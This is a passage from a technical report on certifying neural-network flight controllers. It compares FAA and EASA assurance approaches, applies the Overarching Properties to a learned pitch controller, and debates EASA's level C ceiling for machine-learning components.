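| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Proved limits on commands inside the ODD, and a record of what happens beyond it |
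| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average error of 0.30 degrees on flights kept out of training |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the true average error is below 0.32 degrees |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | A quarter-degree change in angle of attack moves the elevator by at most a quarter of a degree |
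| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the modelling data | Examples in every cell of the ODD that the aeroplane can reach |

One reason to examine the finished network is that networks with nearly identical development records can behave differently. If the pitch team trains twice with the same data, reviews and settings but a different random starting point, the two networks may agree almost everywhere and still give different commands at 8 degrees angle of attack with the flaps extended. Their records would differ by only one number, so if only one network were safe, nobody could tell which from the records.

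Process evidence has an advantage when the measurements share a flaw with the training. If the simulator overstates the lift of an iced wing, and the team takes both its training and its test data from that simulator, all six characteristics may look excellent. An engineer who reviews how the team made and validated the simulator may find the mistake, which measuring the network against the simulated data cannot reveal.

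The two camps are closer than this suggests. The FAA's sixth characteristic concerns data, which is a process matter. EASA also requires tests of the network on the flight computer, and under its objective LM-03 an applicant who wants credit for the training environment may have to qualify it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would prefer applicants to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network. The draft standard's developers say that it takes a performance-based approach. The remaining disagreement is over whether good measurements can make up for a gap in the development records, or good records for a weak measurement.

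The FAA's emphasis seems better for the learned controller. Engineers can prove limits on the behavior of a network with 128 hidden units, and those limits hold regardless of how it was trained. They can prove far less about a large vision network, so an applicant seeking to certify one depends more on showing that the data and training were sound.

The FAA's definition of behaviour leaves a gap. Under it, an output is unintended when the input lies outside the operational design domain (ODD). If a hidden unit distorted the command inside the ODD, the output would count as intended behaviour with a large error, and an average over all conditions can hide that error. The applicant should add a requirement on the largest error anywhere in the ODD, whether or not the FAA asks for one.

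A manufacturer that wants to sell its aeroplane in both the US and the EU has to satisfy both the FAA and EASA. Under an existing agreement, each agency can accept the other's certification findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge the agencies to use this agreement for AI and to run joint pilot projects. Until that happens, they advise industry to build machine-learning components in a modular way that can meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter. The pitch team should keep the development records EASA asks for from the first day, because it cannot reconstruct later how it chose the data, even though it can still measure the finished network.

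### The Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties would replace detailed objectives with three general properties, leaving the applicant much freer to choose its evidence. Paul and colleagues write that the FAA and NASA are considering them as the foundation for an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards cannot handle. The FAA published their study of the runway alignment system as research in July 2026. It shows what a case based on the properties might look like for a neural network at level A.

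The study applies the properties only to the network and a filter that blocks inputs unlike the training data. The conventional software and hardware around them can follow DO-178C and DO-254. This division would suit the pitch controller, whose monitor, switch and backup need no new means of compliance. For each property, the study states a claim and the premises that would justify it, and leaves each project to supply the evidence.

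To establish intent, the pitch team would have to show that its requirements capture everything people want from the controller. If it omitted a requirement about oscillation, the controller would lack this property, even if the network met all the others. Paul and colleagues extend the property to the training data, because what a network learns from data serves as its low-level requirements. The applicant must show that the data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples.

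To show correctness, the pitch team could offer its proofs, closed-loop analysis and requirements-based tests as evidence that the network meets those requirements. Paul and colleagues would check the network after training and again on the flight computer or a suitable substitute. They use qualification data for both checks and keep it separate from everything the developers worked with, so that neither group can influence the other's result.

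Innocuity requires that any part of the product not needed for its intended behavior do no unacceptable harm. In conventional software, such a part might be a forgotten test mode, which an engineer can identify and either remove or show to be harmless.

### Whether innocuity needs trace links

Applied literally to a network, innocuity requires almost nothing, because it covers only parts that the intended behaviour does not require, and nearly every hidden unit in the learned controller helps to produce some required command. A unit that distorts the command at 8 degrees with the flaps extended may be essential at 4 degrees with the flaps retracted. Because the unit is then a required part, innocuity does not cover the distortion. The distortion would violate correctness if a requirement ruled it out, but unintended behaviour is most dangerous where no requirement applies.

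Paul and colleagues recognise that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Their argument for innocuity therefore deals with failure conditions instead of parts:

1. A safety assessment identifies every behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable effect on the system.
2. Engineers write a requirement to mitigate each one, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.
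3. It follows that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact, since the assessment would have listed the effect and a requirement would have dealt with it.

The third step is valid only if the list from the first step is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for a non-deterministic system in a real environment. Their broad definition of a failure condition reduces the difficulty because it puts a wrong output for an ordinary input on the list whatever the cause, so engineers don't need to know which unit was responsible.

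That entry still needs a mitigation, and Paul and colleagues rely on comparing three networks, which removes only part of the danger. An authority should therefore ask whether every failure condition has a mitigation and how often each mitigation works.

The learned controller could satisfy the argument in two ways. The monitor and backup can handle wrong commands after the network issues them, in which case innocuity depends on how many errors the monitor misses. Or the team can rely on its proofs that the network's command stays close to the backup's, if the safety engineers find every command within the proved limits harmless.

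An applicant can show innocuity without trace links if something limits the output of the whole network tightly enough to be safe. This is possible for a pitch controller, whose output can be kept close to a reviewed formula. Nobody can write such a formula for a network that detects runways in camera images, so the applicant has to rely on redundancy and monitoring instead.

Applying the properties to networks is still a research proposal. An applicant could propose them to the FAA in an issue paper, with a plan as detailed as the one DO-178C requires, but should expect long discussions about what counts as enough evidence. Paul and colleagues list several questions they could not answer, including how to test efficiently whether data are representative and how to detect a network's failures in flight.

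### The argument over the ceiling at level C

EASA and the joint committee defend the ceiling mainly by citing limited experience with the technology. Some likely applicants seem to agree. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the current consensus is that the technology needs more proven reliability before it is used in the most safety-critical functions. They also report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential in areas such as autonomous flight control, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

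Hardly anyone argues publicly that the authorities should lift the ceiling today. Most of its opponents are working on systems that would need it lifted. Daedalean planned a level B emergency landing system, and Paul and colleagues built their argument around a level A example. Paul and colleagues found their results promising, but wrote that challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments.

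One objection to the ceiling is that it sets the same limit for every network, whether a controller with 4,801 parameters and a set of proofs or a vision network with 100 million parameters and no proofs. EASA's second reason for the ceiling, the lack of methods for the hardest objectives, applies much more strongly to the vision network. A limit based on what the applicant can prove would be fairer but harder to administer, and authorities have little practice in judging such proofs.

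The ceiling is also most restrictive for functions that have no conventional alternative. The pitch team can put its network behind a monitor and a backup control law, but a company that wants to land an aeroplane by camera where there is no radio guidance may have no such backup. It then cannot lower the network's level by changing the architecture, so the ceiling rules out the product.

Waiting for experience may not resolve the matter either. Suppose 500 aeroplanes with level C networks each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, without a dangerous error and without any change to the network. That is 15 million hours, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be

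3 / 15,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

which misses even the limit for a hazardous condition, let alone a catastrophic one. Experience of this kind can show whether EASA's guidance catches the mistakes that developers actually make, and that would be useful. It cannot supply the missing methods for levels A and B.

On balance, the ceiling is reasonable as a general rule for now, because an authority that accepted a level A network today would have no agreed way to check the applicant's case. It is least convincing for small networks whose behaviour engineers can bound by proof. An applicant with such a network might do best to certify it at level C behind a monitor and include the proofs anyway, so that EASA has a worked example when it reconsiders the ceiling.
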